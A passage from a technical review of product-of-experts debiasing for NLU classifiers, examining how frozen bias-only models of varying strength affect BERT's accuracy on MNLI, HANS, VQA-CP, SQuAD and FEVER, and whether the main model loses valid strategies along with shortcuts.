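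The result on MNLI Hard is less reassuring. The frozen model was the same hypothesis-only classifier used to filter the test, so it gets every test example wrong. Compared with ordinary training, training against it raised the main model's accuracy by 4.2 points on these examples but lowered it by 7.4 on the full set. Since Hard examples make up about 45% of the full set, accuracy on the remaining Easy examples fell from roughly 91% to 75%. This left the main model less accurate on the Easy examples than on the Hard ones, which suggests that it had learned to use the shortcut in reverse rather than ignore it.

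In the same experiment, training against a hypothesis-only model raised HANS accuracy only from 61.04% to 62.23%, as expected, because a hypothesis-only model cannot see word overlap. The 2019 model built from overlap features had reached 67.92%. The effect therefore depends on which shortcut the frozen model has learned, as the theory predicts, and does not come simply from making training harder.

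### Penalty weights chosen on the test set

Clark and colleagues tuned the entropy penalty on the test sets, which is a fair reason to discount the best 2019 scores on VQA-CP and Adversarial SQuAD. But plain learned-mixin, which lacks the penalty, accounts for 9.5 of the 12.9 points gained on VQA-CP. Bias product accounts for half of the 9.3 points gained on Adversarial SQuAD, and on HANS it did better than the tuned version. Two earlier adversarial training methods, whose models were also selected on the test set, reached only 41.17% and 42.33% on VQA-CP, so the tuning does not explain the lead over them.

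In their 2020 experiments, Clark and colleagues set aside 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 VQA-CP test questions, chose the penalty on those and tested on the rest. The gain was 12.7 points, nearly the same as in 2019, although the main model was different and much stronger. Overfitting to particular test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gain. But the questions they set aside have the same reversed answers as the ones they tested on. Choosing the penalty this way for a new task would require labelled examples on which the shortcut fails, and there might not be any.

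Choosing the best column of a results table after seeing it is also a kind of tuning on the test, and the best column differed between VQA-CP and HANS. Designing the frozen model around the test can have the same effect. On Adversarial SQuAD, Clark and colleagues left pronouns and numbers out of the frozen model's word matching because the distractor sentences never share them with the question. With those words included, bias product scored 44.41% instead of 47.17%, so more than half of its gain depended on knowing how Jia and Liang had built the distractors.

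### Weak learners that find the shortcuts themselves

Someone has to find a shortcut before they can build a frozen model for it by hand. Sanh and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so they used TinyBERT as their frozen model. It has 4 million parameters, while the main model, BERT, has 110 million. They trained TinyBERT in the ordinary way on the same full MNLI examples as BERT, without targeting any shortcut, and it reached about 67% accuracy.

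To see what TinyBERT had learned, the researchers hand-sorted 1,000 training examples that it had confidently got wrong. It had wrongly predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly always where the hypothesis contained a negation (43% of the total). It had wrongly predicted entailment for another 51%, mostly where the two sentences shared at least five words (also 43% of the total). In one of these, the premise is about conservatives conceding that a safety net may be necessary, and the hypothesis replaces "conservatives" with "Democrats". Words with a negative tone, such as "dull" and "boring", also seemed to make TinyBERT more likely to predict contradiction, a pattern the researchers had not been looking for.

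So 86% of these errors fit a known shortcut, which is good evidence that TinyBERT uses negation and word overlap, but the figure overstates how completely those shortcuts describe the model. Five shared words is a loose criterion, particularly for long sentences, and Sanh and colleagues don't say how common such pairs are in MNLI as a whole. Looking only at errors also selects for shortcuts, since errors are where shortcuts fail. TinyBERT's correct predictions could rest partly on valid strategies, which a sample of errors wouldn't show.

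With TinyBERT frozen, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.74% to 56.41%. Accuracy fell from 98.12% to 81.13% on the entailed half and from 84.52% to 81.35% on MNLI. The average of the two HANS halves rose by 6.3 points, slightly more than with the hand-built overlap model, and BERT kept far more of its accuracy on entailed pairs than it did with that model. The standard deviations over six runs were between 6 and 8 points for each half, so small differences between methods mean little. Adding ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3 recovered 2 of the 3 points lost on MNLI but lowered accuracy on the non-entailed half by 15 points.

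The method helped less on other test sets. Accuracy on MNLI Hard did not improve (76.96% before and 76.54% after), even though many of TinyBERT's errors had involved negation. F1 rose by less than a point on Adversarial SQuAD and fell by 5.6 points on ordinary SQuAD. Results were better on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 55.13% to 59.95% on a version balanced so that the claim alone does not predict the label, while in-distribution accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

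Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, weakened the frozen model by limiting its data instead of its size. They used a full-size BERT with the same design as the main model, but trained it on only 2,000 random MNLI examples for three epochs. They then ran it on the rest of the training set and froze its predictions. It had not been trained on those examples, so it could not have memorised their labels. TinyBERT, by contrast, had been trained on the same examples it later made predictions for.

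On HANS, Utama and colleagues' product of experts raised accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5%, compared with 67.9% for the hand-built model of Clark and colleagues. Accuracy on non-entailed examples rose from 7.4% to 42.2% in the subsequence group and from 14.5% to 49.8% in the constituent group. Accuracy on MNLI dropped from 84.5% to 80.7%, about 2 points below the hand-built version. Utama and colleagues suspect that their frozen model picks up more kinds of shortcut than a hand-built one does, so the main model loses more of its training data. They reduced this drop somewhat by gradually weakening the frozen model's influence during training.

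They also trained a classifier to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The frozen model needed only 500 training examples. On PAWS, a test set of pairs that share most of their words, F1 for the pairs with different meanings rose from 17.6% to 69.4%. But F1 for true duplicates fell from 87.9% to 77.4% on the original data and from 48.7% to 44.1% on PAWS.

These results are less open to the objection about tuning, because Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and the number of passes using only training data, with no HANS or PAWS examples. They wanted a frozen model that got 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples right and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. The second criterion is odd because the theory calls for accurate probabilities, and a model that is right two times in three but almost always assigns its prediction a probability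 above 0.9 is badly overconfident.

### Do weak models learn shortcuts first?

Using either kind of weak learner assumes that a model with little capacity or little data will learn the shortcut before it learns anything valid. Utama and colleagues tested this by adding a code for a label to the start of the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI examples. In one version, the code was right in 90% of these cases. Early in training, BERT scored about 100% on test examples with a correct code and almost 0% on those with a wrong one, so it was relying on the code. By the end, it scored 97.1% with a correct code and 61.7% with a wrong one. It had learned the shortcut first and much of the task later, but it still used the shortcut.

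*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) points out that methods of this kind depend on assumptions about learning speed that nobody had justified theoretically. It studies a problem in which every input is a long list of numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a small fraction of cases. The paper proves that a two-layer network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network on small random batches, learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. As the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails, even after enough training to learn the real rule had the shortcut been absent.

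That last result requires λ to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Exceptions in real data are more common, as with the 11% of MNLI pairs that break the overlap rule. When λ stays constant, the proof still covers the early phase, when the shortcut grows fastest. For later training, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut. Utama and colleagues saw the same pattern in BERT.

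The order can also be the other way round. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that the shortcut is learned first if

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the valid features, and α is the share of training examples on which the shortcut is right. The factor 2α − 1 is α minus 1 − α, because examples that break the shortcut pull against those that follow it. With α at 89%, as for the overlap rule, the shortcut has to be about 1.3 times as strong as the valid features. With α at 60%, it has to be five times as strong. The proof applies to a simplified, nearly linear account of how networks train, and Fazla and Hashemi leave "strength" without a strict definition, so one cannot look at a dataset and read off whether it meets the condition. In photographs of birds against land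 or water, they did observe a network responding to the background well before it responded to the bird.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows the effect of a shortcut's strength using images of handwritten digits with one added pixel that predicts the label. Stochastic gradient descent favours the digit when the pixel is faint, because the digit is then the more dominant feature. When the pixel is bright, it favours the pixel and does worse than Muon, a newer training algorithm that learns both features at about the same time.

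For a frozen model trained on a small sample, the most relevant account is in Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression. Describing a dataset takes some bits for the model and some for every label that the model predicts poorly, and the learner settles on whichever model makes the total smallest. A complicated model is worth its cost only if there are enough examples to save bits on. The valid strategy overtakes a simpler shortcut when the number of examples exceeds

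N = (extra bits to describe the valid model) / (bits it saves per example)

Suppose the valid strategy takes 20,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.2 bits per example. It then gives a shorter total description only beyond 100,000 examples, so a model trained on 2,000 would learn the shortcut. This supports what Utama and colleagues did, provided the shortcut is simpler than the valid strategy. Marty and colleagues also consider shortcuts that are more complicated. They mark images of digits with small watermarks from a large bank of patterns, which a network would have to memorise one by one. Here their theory predicts that small samples favour the valid feature, the digit's shape. A frozen model trained on such a sample would learn the valid strategy, and training the main model against it would discourage the main model from learning that strategy.

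Negation and word overlap are among the simplest shortcuts, so MNLI is a favourable case for the premise. Even there, the weak models had each learned more than one shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained ten small-sample models with different random seeds. One learned nothing, and the other nine scored 72% to 77% on the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right and 48% to 50% on those it gets wrong. Sanh and colleagues report 46.65% for TinyBERT on MNLI Hard, where the hypothesis-only shortcut alone would score close to zero. Word overlap must account for some of the difference, and genuine inference may account for the rest. A model can reach the target of 60% to 70% accuracy with either, so reaching it doesn't show which one the model uses.

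## Reports of near-chance accuracy when the frozen model is stronger

In 2020, two groups reported that the main model performed very badly when the frozen model was good at the task as a whole. One group gave scores, and the other only described the failure in a sentence.

### Clark and colleagues' failed runs

Clark and colleagues proposed training a smaller and a larger model together. In the same paper, they also tried their own 2019 methods on the same pairs of models, using the smaller one as the frozen model. They write that this "always leads to poor performance, sometimes to levels close to random chance."

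The reports of these runs include no table, no breakdown by task and no *ablation* (a rerun with one component changed to see what caused the result). They also don't specify whether the poor scores were in-distribution or out-of-distribution. "Close to random chance" could mean an accuracy anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on the task.

They do describe the smaller models, which they had chosen for the joint method. Each had at most half as many parameters as its main model but had to do well when trained alone, so that it could learn many kinds of shortcut. One task was sorting ImageNet photographs into six groups of animals, where the shortcut is the background, such as water behind fish. In the table, the main model's scores are in-distribution results from ordinary training, and the chance levels for the digits and animals are calculated.

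| Task | Main model | Smaller model | Smaller model alone | Main model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with added colours | A convolutional layer and a 128-unit layer | A 128-unit layer | No figure | 90–95% | 10%, or 25% for Split |
| Visual question answering | LXMERT | A 2,048-unit layer that receives LXMERT's intermediate representations | 67% | 73.4% | No fixed level |
| MNLI | BERT | Word vectors with attention between the two sentences | No figure | 84.3% | 33% |
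| Animal photographs | ResNet-18, an image classifier | A small classifier attached to ResNet-18's early layers | About 81% | 90.7% | 17% |

Unlike the hand-built models, these smaller models receive the whole input. The MNLI model compares the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis, and the visual question answering model receives both the image and the question. On VQA v2, the smaller model alone comes within about 6 points of LXMERT.

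The failure is hard to interpret because Clark and colleagues leave out two details. They don't say which of the 2019 methods failed. A collapse would be more surprising with plain learned-mixin, which can switch the frozen model off. They also don't say how they froze the smaller model on the two image tasks, where it branches off from the main model and shares some of its layers. They could have frozen the shared layers or made a separate copy. If they froze the shared layers, the main model could no longer adapt them, which might have lowered its accuracy for a reason unrelated to shortcuts.

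The claim still deserves some weight. Clark and colleagues had developed the frozen method themselves, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the near-chance accuracy. The same pairs of models also did better than ordinary training when trained jointly with their new technique, so the smaller models were not simply unsuitable as partners. Clark and colleagues suspect that the frozen models had learned valid strategies along with the shortcuts, and that the main model then avoided both.

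### Frozen BERT models of increasing size

Sanh and colleagues tested the effect of the frozen model's strength more directly. They kept BERT as the main model and trained it on MNLI against smaller versions of BERT, from TinyBERT with 4.4 million parameters to MediumBERT with 41.4 million. Their description of the method says the weak model is frozen, so when they write that the main model was "trained jointly" with MediumBERT, they probably mean that the two were combined in an ensemble, not that both were learning.

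As the frozen model grew, the main model's accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then sharply. Its accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose up to a point. With MediumBERT as the frozen model, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MNLI.

The overall HANS score is therefore 50%. The following table, calculated from Sanh and colleagues' scores, gives the share of each half that the main model labelled as entailment. The last column is the difference between the two shares, which is zero for a model that can't tell the halves apart, however often it answers "entailment".

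| Training of the main model | MNLI accuracy | Entailed pairs labelled entailment | Non-entailed pairs labelled entailment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 73.3% | 24.9 |
| Against frozen TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 43.6% | 37.5 |
| Against frozen MediumBERT | 28% | 3% | 3% | 0 |

Training against TinyBERT made the main model better at separating the two halves. After training against MediumBERT, the main model labelled 97% of the pairs in both halves as non-entailment, whereas random guessing would have labelled 67% that way. It had learned to reject entailment when the two sentences use the same words, almost regardless of what they mean.

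An overall HANS score near 50% would not be alarming by itself. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained BERT on MNLI in the ordinary way with two software implementations and got 54% on HANS with one and 69% with the other. They also found published scores as low as 50.0%. But their BERT still scored about 84% on MNLI both times, so it had learned the training task, unlike the main model trained against MediumBERT.

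The model's 28% accuracy on MNLI is below the 33% expected from guessing. MNLI's development sets contain about 9,800 pairs each, so luck would move a random guesser's score by only about half a percentage point. Avoiding the entailment label does not explain the shortfall either, because a model that guessed between the other two labels would get half of the neutral and contradiction pairs right, which is again 33% overall. To score reliably below that, a model must have learned something about the labels and answered against it on some pairs. Sanh and colleagues do not break the 28% down by label, so it is unclear on which pairs this happened.

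Sanh and colleagues present the sweep as a trade-off, in which stronger frozen models "encourage out-of-distribution generalization at the expense of in-distribution performance." Here they count only the non-entailed half of HANS as out-of-distribution, and group the entailed half with MNLI because the overlap rule gives the right answer on entailed examples. That grouping is reasonable, but a high score on the non-entailed half is evidence of generalisation only if the model also recognises true entailments.

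With both halves included, there is a trade-off only at the weak end of the sweep, where using a frozen TinyBERT raised HANS accuracy and slightly lowered MNLI accuracy. With a frozen MediumBERT, the main model did worse on both tests than after ordinary training.

### How strong the frozen models were

Bhargava and colleagues trained the same series of small BERT models on MNLI, and their results give a good idea of how strong MediumBERT was. Their BERT-medium, almost certainly the same model, scored about 80% on MNLI, only 4 points below full-size BERT, but 51% to 52% on HANS. The smallest model scored 64% to 67% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, so BERT-medium was much better on MNLI but barely better on HANS. BERT-medium probably still followed the overlap rule, although we can't confirm this from an average over both halves of HANS.

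The frozen model's accuracy on the task matters more than its number of parameters. Utama and colleagues froze a small-sample model that was more than twice as large as MediumBERT but much less accurate, and their main model lost only about 4 points on MNLI. Freezing TinyBERT, which was 17 points less accurate than ordinary BERT, also did no serious damage. MediumBERT was about 4 points behind, and the smaller models of Clark and colleagues were 6 and 10 points behind on the two tasks for which they give figures. This suggests that the method fails when the frozen model is nearly as good as the main model, but the evidence comes from very few cases, and Clark and colleagues don't say how far accuracy fell on either of those two tasks.

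### Attempts at replication

A limited search found no independent replication of either result and no other report of collapse with a frozen auxiliary model. Two recent papers are related but test different setups. Mathew reports only a small drop in SNLI accuracy, from 89.30% to 89.10%, but the method is not a true product of experts, and its bias-only model receives only the hypothesis. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compares thirteen methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition. Several use an auxiliary model, but they train it alongside the main model and never freeze it.

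Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) came closest to a second sweep in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*. They trained bias-only models of five sizes, up to a full-size BERT, and trained another full-size BERT against each in a product of experts. But they trained each bias-only model only on examples containing one shortcut, such as MNLI pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They then tested the main model on exceptions, examples where the shortcut is present but suggests the wrong label.

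The table gives the main model's accuracy in percent for two of these shortcuts. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Bias-only model | Word overlap: MNLI | Word overlap: exceptions | Negation: MNLI | Negation: exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 80.0 | 45.3 | 82.9 | 77.1 |
| BERT-mini | 80.7 | 43.0 | 82.6 | 75.2 |
| BERT-small | 82.0 | 40.7 | 82.0 | 73.3 |
| BERT-medium | 82.0 | 36.8 | 80.3 | 72.4 |
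| BERT-base (full size) | 82.7 | 37.8 | 83.6 | 60.8 |

Accuracy on MNLI never fell below 80%. With BERT-medium and the overlap shortcut, it was 82%, whereas Sanh and colleagues found 28% with a model of the same size. Ordinary training gave 83.8% on MNLI and 28.6% on the overlap exceptions. Every bias-only model in the overlap experiment improved accuracy on the exceptions, though the larger ones tended to improve it less.

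As the bias-only model grew from the smallest size to the largest, accuracy on examples where the negation shortcut fails fell by 16 points, far more than the variation between runs. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 80% and 84%, so the in-distribution score alone would not have revealed the problem. The decline also does not fit the trade-off that Sanh and colleagues describe, since stronger bias-only models made the main model worse on the examples that debiasing is meant to improve.

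Zhao and colleagues also found no collapse on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, where they trained the bias-only models on examples whose label BERT could predict from the claim without the evidence. With a full-size BERT as the bias-only model, in-distribution accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.1% from ordinary training. Accuracy on examples that BERT got wrong from the claim alone rose from 82.5% to 89.8%.

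These experiments show that a large bias-only model doesn't always ruin the main model. They don't contradict the two reports of failure, because the training data was so different. The roughly 2,400 overlap pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI's training set are mostly entailments, so a bias-only model of any size trained on such pairs can do well by nearly always answering "entailment". MediumBERT was trained on all of MNLI and had to learn much more to reach 80%. Zhao and colleagues also mention combining the two models' predictions "only on the examples having" the negation shortcut. If they did the same for word overlap, the main model received ordinary training on more than 99% of MNLI, and a collapse would have been very unlikely.

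## The view that the main model is pushed away from valid strategies

In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues explain their failed runs in two sentences, and they call the explanation only the "likely cause". Spelled out, it is a short argument:

1. The smaller model, trained alone, learned valid strategies as well as shortcuts.
2. Training against a frozen model keeps the main model from using whatever the frozen model learned.
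3. So the main model avoided valid strategies and did badly.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the main model had no other valid strategy for the task. If another valid strategy gave the same answers, the main model could lose one and still score well with the other.

### What a strong model learns on its own

Even crude models seem to learn some valid strategies. A classifier trained by He and colleagues adds up the word vectors of each sentence and ignores word order. It scored 66.1% on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 35.4%. They used it as a bias-only model, but they grant that the words in a sentence narrow down what it can mean, so fitting shortcuts doesn't fully explain its accuracy. Clark and colleagues' smaller models could use more information than this classifier.

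Their experiments with joint training support the same conclusion. When they replaced the small model with a second copy of the large model, the results were consistently poor, often worse than with no debiasing. The copy often matched or beat the model they meant to keep on in-distribution data, which suggested to them that it had learned complex patterns. On the animal photographs, they attached the small model to the main network after its first block of layers. Attaching it after the second block gave slightly smaller gains, and attaching it after the third did harm. On MNLI, they got no benefit from a small model built on layer 3 or layer 6 of BERT.

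The first premise is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the frozen models' accuracy in the failed runs came from valid strategies.

A frozen model's input may matter more than its size. In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) trained BERT on the fact-checking dataset FEVER against a frozen full-size BERT given only the claims. With some ordinary cross-entropy added to the loss, the main model scored 65.2% on the balanced test. It scored 62.6% against a frozen TinyBERT given both claims and evidence. This fits the avoidance view, because a claim-only model cannot learn to check a claim against evidence, however large it is. However, the difference between the scores is about as large as the variation between runs.

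Mathew describes product-of-experts training much more favourably, as "preserving the contribution of informative examples". That claim is more plausible when the frozen model reads only the hypothesis, as Mathew's does, than when it reads the whole input.

### What the objective leaves for the main model

Suppose both models give the same output for each of 100 training pairs. Eighty pairs are labelled entailment, ten neutral and ten contradiction, and the 80% rate of entailment reflects sound evidence in the sentences, not a shortcut. The main model's output at the optimum derived earlier is the true probabilities divided by the frozen model's probabilities, then normalised. The table gives this output for four frozen models. The last two columns give the combined gradient on the entailment logit at the start of training, when the main model assigns equal probability to each label. One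 column covers the pairs that raise the logit, and the other covers the pairs that lower it.

| Frozen model (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Main model at the optimum | Upward pull from the 80 entailed pairs | Downward pull from the other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 80%, 10%, 10% | 53.3 | 6.7 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 67%, 17%, 17% | 40 | 10 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 16 | 16 |
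| 95%, 2.5%, 2.5% | 10%, 45%, 45% | 4 | 19 |

If the frozen model has learned part of the valid evidence, the main model becomes less confident but still answers correctly. If the frozen model matches the true probabilities, the main model has nothing left to learn. The 80 ordinary pairs and the 20 exceptions then have equal total influence on training, and the main model ends up guessing. If the frozen model is more confident than the evidence warrants, the 20 exceptions outweigh the 80 ordinary pairs, and the main model learns to answer against entailment.

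The two papers by Clark and colleagues describe the effect differently. In 2019, they wrote that the main model has "no incentive to learn" what the frozen model has captured. In 2020, they wrote that the method prevents the main model from using it. A missing incentive to learn a strategy can lower accuracy to chance, but a score reliably below chance, such as the 28% on MNLI after training against MediumBERT, requires the main model to go against a strategy's predictions.

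For two labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that the main model at the optimum rejects the most probable label if and only if the frozen model gives that label more than its true probability. They call this a *false reversal* when the valid features also favour the rejected label. With three labels, the main model picks the label whose true probability is highest relative to the probability the frozen model gives it. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, and the frozen model gives 45%, 30% and 25%. The frozen model underrates the first label, but it underrates the second by a larger proportion, so the main model gives 39%, 47% and 14% and picks the second.

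The main model can oppose the frozen model even when the frozen model isn't overconfident on average. Suppose the 80% is an average over two equally common kinds of pair that the main model can distinguish and the frozen model can't. Entailment is right for 95% of one kind and 65% of the other, with the remainder split evenly between the other two labels. The frozen model gives entailment 80% for both kinds, which is correct on average. The main model's optimum is then 70% entailment for the clearer kind and 19% for the less clear kind, where it answers neutral or contradiction. Its accuracy is about 56%, compared with 80% for a classifier that always answers entailment. This is the intended correction if the frozen model's 80% came from a shortcut, but the main model has lost a good answer if the 80% came from valid evidence.

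### How completely the objective removes a strategy

The main model does not always lose everything the frozen model learned. In one of their 2019 synthetic tests, Clark and colleagues added a token to the hypothesis that matched the label 80% of the time, and gave the frozen model only this token. This is close to the ideal case for bias product, because conditional independence holds. The main model scored 81.3% where the token was still informative and 76.3% where it was random. This 5-point gap is much smaller than the 17-point gap after ordinary training, but the main model still followed the token a little. In the test described earlier, where a second token showed whether the first was reliable, the main model learned a reversed shortcut, so training can remove too much as well as too little. Both tests used planted shortcuts, so neither measures what happens to a valid strategy.

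The loss depends only on the two models' outputs, so two strategies that give the same answer have the same loss. Clark and colleagues raised this problem in 2019. They wrote that one would ideally block the bias-only model's method and make the main model solve the same examples another way, but this would require control over how it solves each example.

The main model and the bias-only model often work differently. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) compared ordinary main models with bias-only models on MNLI and FEVER. On a third to a half of the examples, the bias-only model could not predict what the main model would do, and the two relied on very different parts of the input. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that a correct prediction by the bias-only model doesn't show that an example contains a shortcut.

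This objection changes the avoidance argument without refuting it. On an example the frozen model confidently gets right, the main model gains little from any strategy, including a valid one the frozen model never learned. But such a strategy still helps on the examples the frozen model gets wrong. The strategies most at risk are those that fail on the same examples as the frozen model, because they add nothing to its predictions.

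### Restoring simple knowledge by pruning answers

The best evidence that a main model can lack valid rules learned by the smaller model it is paired with comes from the 2020 experiments on VQA-CP. Clark and colleagues worried that the small model would learn simple but valid rules in place of the large model, such as that a "How many" question needs a number. They therefore added *answer-candidate pruning*, which discards every answer whose probability under the small model is below a threshold at test time. The large model then chooses among the rest. They set the threshold low enough that pruning discarded the right answer less than 0.1% of the time on in-distribution data.

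A simplified example shows why this might help. Suppose the true probabilities for one "How many" question are 70% for "2", 28% for "3", and 1% each for "green" and "yes". A small model that knows only the question type gives 49%, 49%, 1% and 1%. Dividing the true probabilities by these and normalising gives the large model 36%, 14%, 25% and 25%. The ratio of "2" to "3" is unchanged, so the large model has kept the information from the image, but it now ranks "green" above "3". With many more candidates, a small training error could put an absurd answer first. Discarding "green" and "yes" and normalising again returns "2" to 71% and "3" to 29%.

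Clark and colleagues trained all the ensembles in the next table jointly, so the small model was never frozen. Their full method also pushes the two models towards conditional independence given the label. One variant treats part of this constraint as fixed when computing gradients, another drops the constraint, and a third replaces it with an adversary. The adversary is an extra classifier trained to predict one model's output from the other's, while the two models are trained to make that prediction fail. The figures are accuracies in percent.

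| Training | VQA-CP test: no pruning | VQA-CP test: pruning | In-distribution: no pruning | In-distribution: pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.10 | 68.44 | 72.72 | 74.03 |
| Constraint partly fixed | 47.55 | 61.64 | 55.54 | 67.99 |
| No constraint | 37.32 | 59.10 | 49.28 | 67.56 |
| Adversary | 26.16 | 66.08 | 37.47 | 72.17 |
| Ordinary training | 57.65 | – | 76.95 | – |

The ensemble without the constraint most resembles training against a frozen model, because it is essentially a plain product of two models. Used alone, its large model did 20 points worse than ordinary training on the VQA-CP test and 28 points worse in-distribution. Pruning recovered 22 points on the VQA-CP test and 18 in-distribution. Pruning only deletes answers, so on every question it corrected, the large model had already ranked the right answer above all the remaining candidates. The large model had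 therefore learned to choose among sensible answers without learning to reject the others.

Pruning could also bring back the small model's shortcuts, which may explain some of the in-distribution gain. The gain on the VQA-CP test is better evidence that pruning restores valid knowledge, because the usual training answers are wrong there and a restored shortcut should mostly lower accuracy.

The size of the loss depended on how hard training pushed the small model to solve the task alone. In the table, the small model's own training loss had a weight of 0.2. With a weight of 0.1, which Clark and colleagues chose using data like the test set, the ensemble without the constraint scored 55.8% before pruning and 65.4% after it, a gain of 10 points instead of 22. This fits the avoidance view, since a small model under less pressure to predict well would take over less of the valid knowledge.

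These results still don't show what happened in the frozen runs. In joint training, each model adapts to the other, whereas a frozen model stays fixed throughout. Clark and colleagues don't report trying pruning on the frozen runs that failed. They also had no small model to prune with after ordinary training, so the table can't show how much an ordinary classifier would gain from pruning.

### A weak learner that may know something useful

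Sanh and colleagues found some sign of the same problem with a frozen TinyBERT on SQuAD. Their table of F1 scores, in percent, includes two versions of Adversarial SQuAD. AddSent uses distractors chosen to mislead an older reading model, while AddOneSent adds a distractor chosen without regard to any model.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary training | 41.08 | 16.02 | 18.63 |
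| BERT, ordinary training | 88.68 | 53.98 | 58.84 |
| BERT, product of experts | 83.11 | 54.92 | 58.44 |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 86.49 | 56.80 | 61.04 |

If TinyBERT had learned only shortcuts, adding the ordinary loss back should have made the main model easier to mislead. This happened on HANS, where accuracy on the non-entailed half fell by 15 points. On SQuAD, however, adding the loss back raised both adversarial scores. Sanh and colleagues suggest that TinyBERT "picks up more useful information" on SQuAD, so removing everything it learned may be a mistake.

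The effect is small, and they give no standard deviations for SQuAD. They also varied the weight of the ordinary loss. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.9 lowered F1 on AddSent from 56.67% to 55.06% and raised F1 on ordinary SQuAD from 85.43% to 88.14%. A small weight therefore gave nearly all the benefit on AddSent. But the ordinary loss also restores the gradient on examples that TinyBERT gets right, which could help even if TinyBERT had learned nothing valid.

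Sanh and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI against TinyBERT and tested it on seven other inference test sets. The product of experts raised accuracy from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, which is built from science questions. It lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark and from 81.2% to 78.1% on SNLI Hard. SNLI Hard contains only examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so losing that shortcut can't explain the drop. The main model had lost either a valid strategy or some other shortcut that still works on those examples. Adding the ordinary loss raised accuracy on SNLI Hard to 82.0%, although Sanh and colleagues had tuned the weight of that loss separately on development data from each test set.

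### Tasks with nearly certain labels

The three-label example assumes that the sentences leave real doubt about the label. If the true probabilities were 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the main model would still give the right answer 72% when the frozen model gave it 95%. Many MNLI labels are open to dispute, so the main model can learn to lower the probability of a good answer on that dataset. A picture of a dog or a handwritten 7 usually leaves little doubt. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is one reason the accuracy of the frozen model's probabilities mattered less in their image experiments than in their language ones.

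This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that Clark and colleagues give, because two of their four tasks in 2020 were digits and animal photographs, and they report poor results with frozen models on all four. It is harder still if the network can memorise the training set. If each image occurs once with one label, the ensemble's loss is lowest when the main model predicts every image's training label, whatever the frozen model predicts, as long as the frozen model never gives that label a probability of zero. Their animal classifier reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training data. On such tasks, any avoidance of valid strategies would have to come from which features the network learns while fitting the training data and how those features carry over to new images.

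The formula for the optimum doesn't show that the main model has failed to learn a valid strategy. It describes the best fit with plenty of data and a flexible model, and it determines only the main model's outputs. Two networks with the same outputs on the training data can rely on different features. A network may also keep a feature in its inner layers without using it in its predictions. This possibility is relevant to *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021).

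### Valid for which test data?

Whether a simple cue belongs to a valid strategy depends on where the classifier will be used. He et al. define dataset bias as a feature whose relation to the label changes between training and test data. In their words, "It is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label." For example, a classifier needs the word "not" to interpret a sentence correctly, even if the word's link to contradiction doesn't hold in the test data.

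Some patterns are easy to classify as valid or spurious. "How many" always calls for a number, but "2" is the usual answer only in some datasets. A frozen model that sees the question type learns both patterns and combines them in the same output probabilities, so the product of experts cannot remove one without the other. Word overlap is harder to classify because it is usually right in MNLI but right only half the time in HANS. If a user's sentence pairs resembled MNLI, overlap would be a reliable cue, and training against it would only lower accuracy.

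A drop on one test is therefore weak evidence that the main model has lost a valid strategy, since it may have lost a shortcut that works on that test. The drop to 28% on MNLI is harder to explain that way. A main model that had lost only shortcuts and still used valid strategies should have stayed above chance. Either it no longer had usable valid strategies, or it had them but reversed shortcuts outweighed them. The main model also rejected nearly every entailed pair in HANS, which fits both explanations.

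## Two other explanations: lost training signal and an overconfident bias-only model

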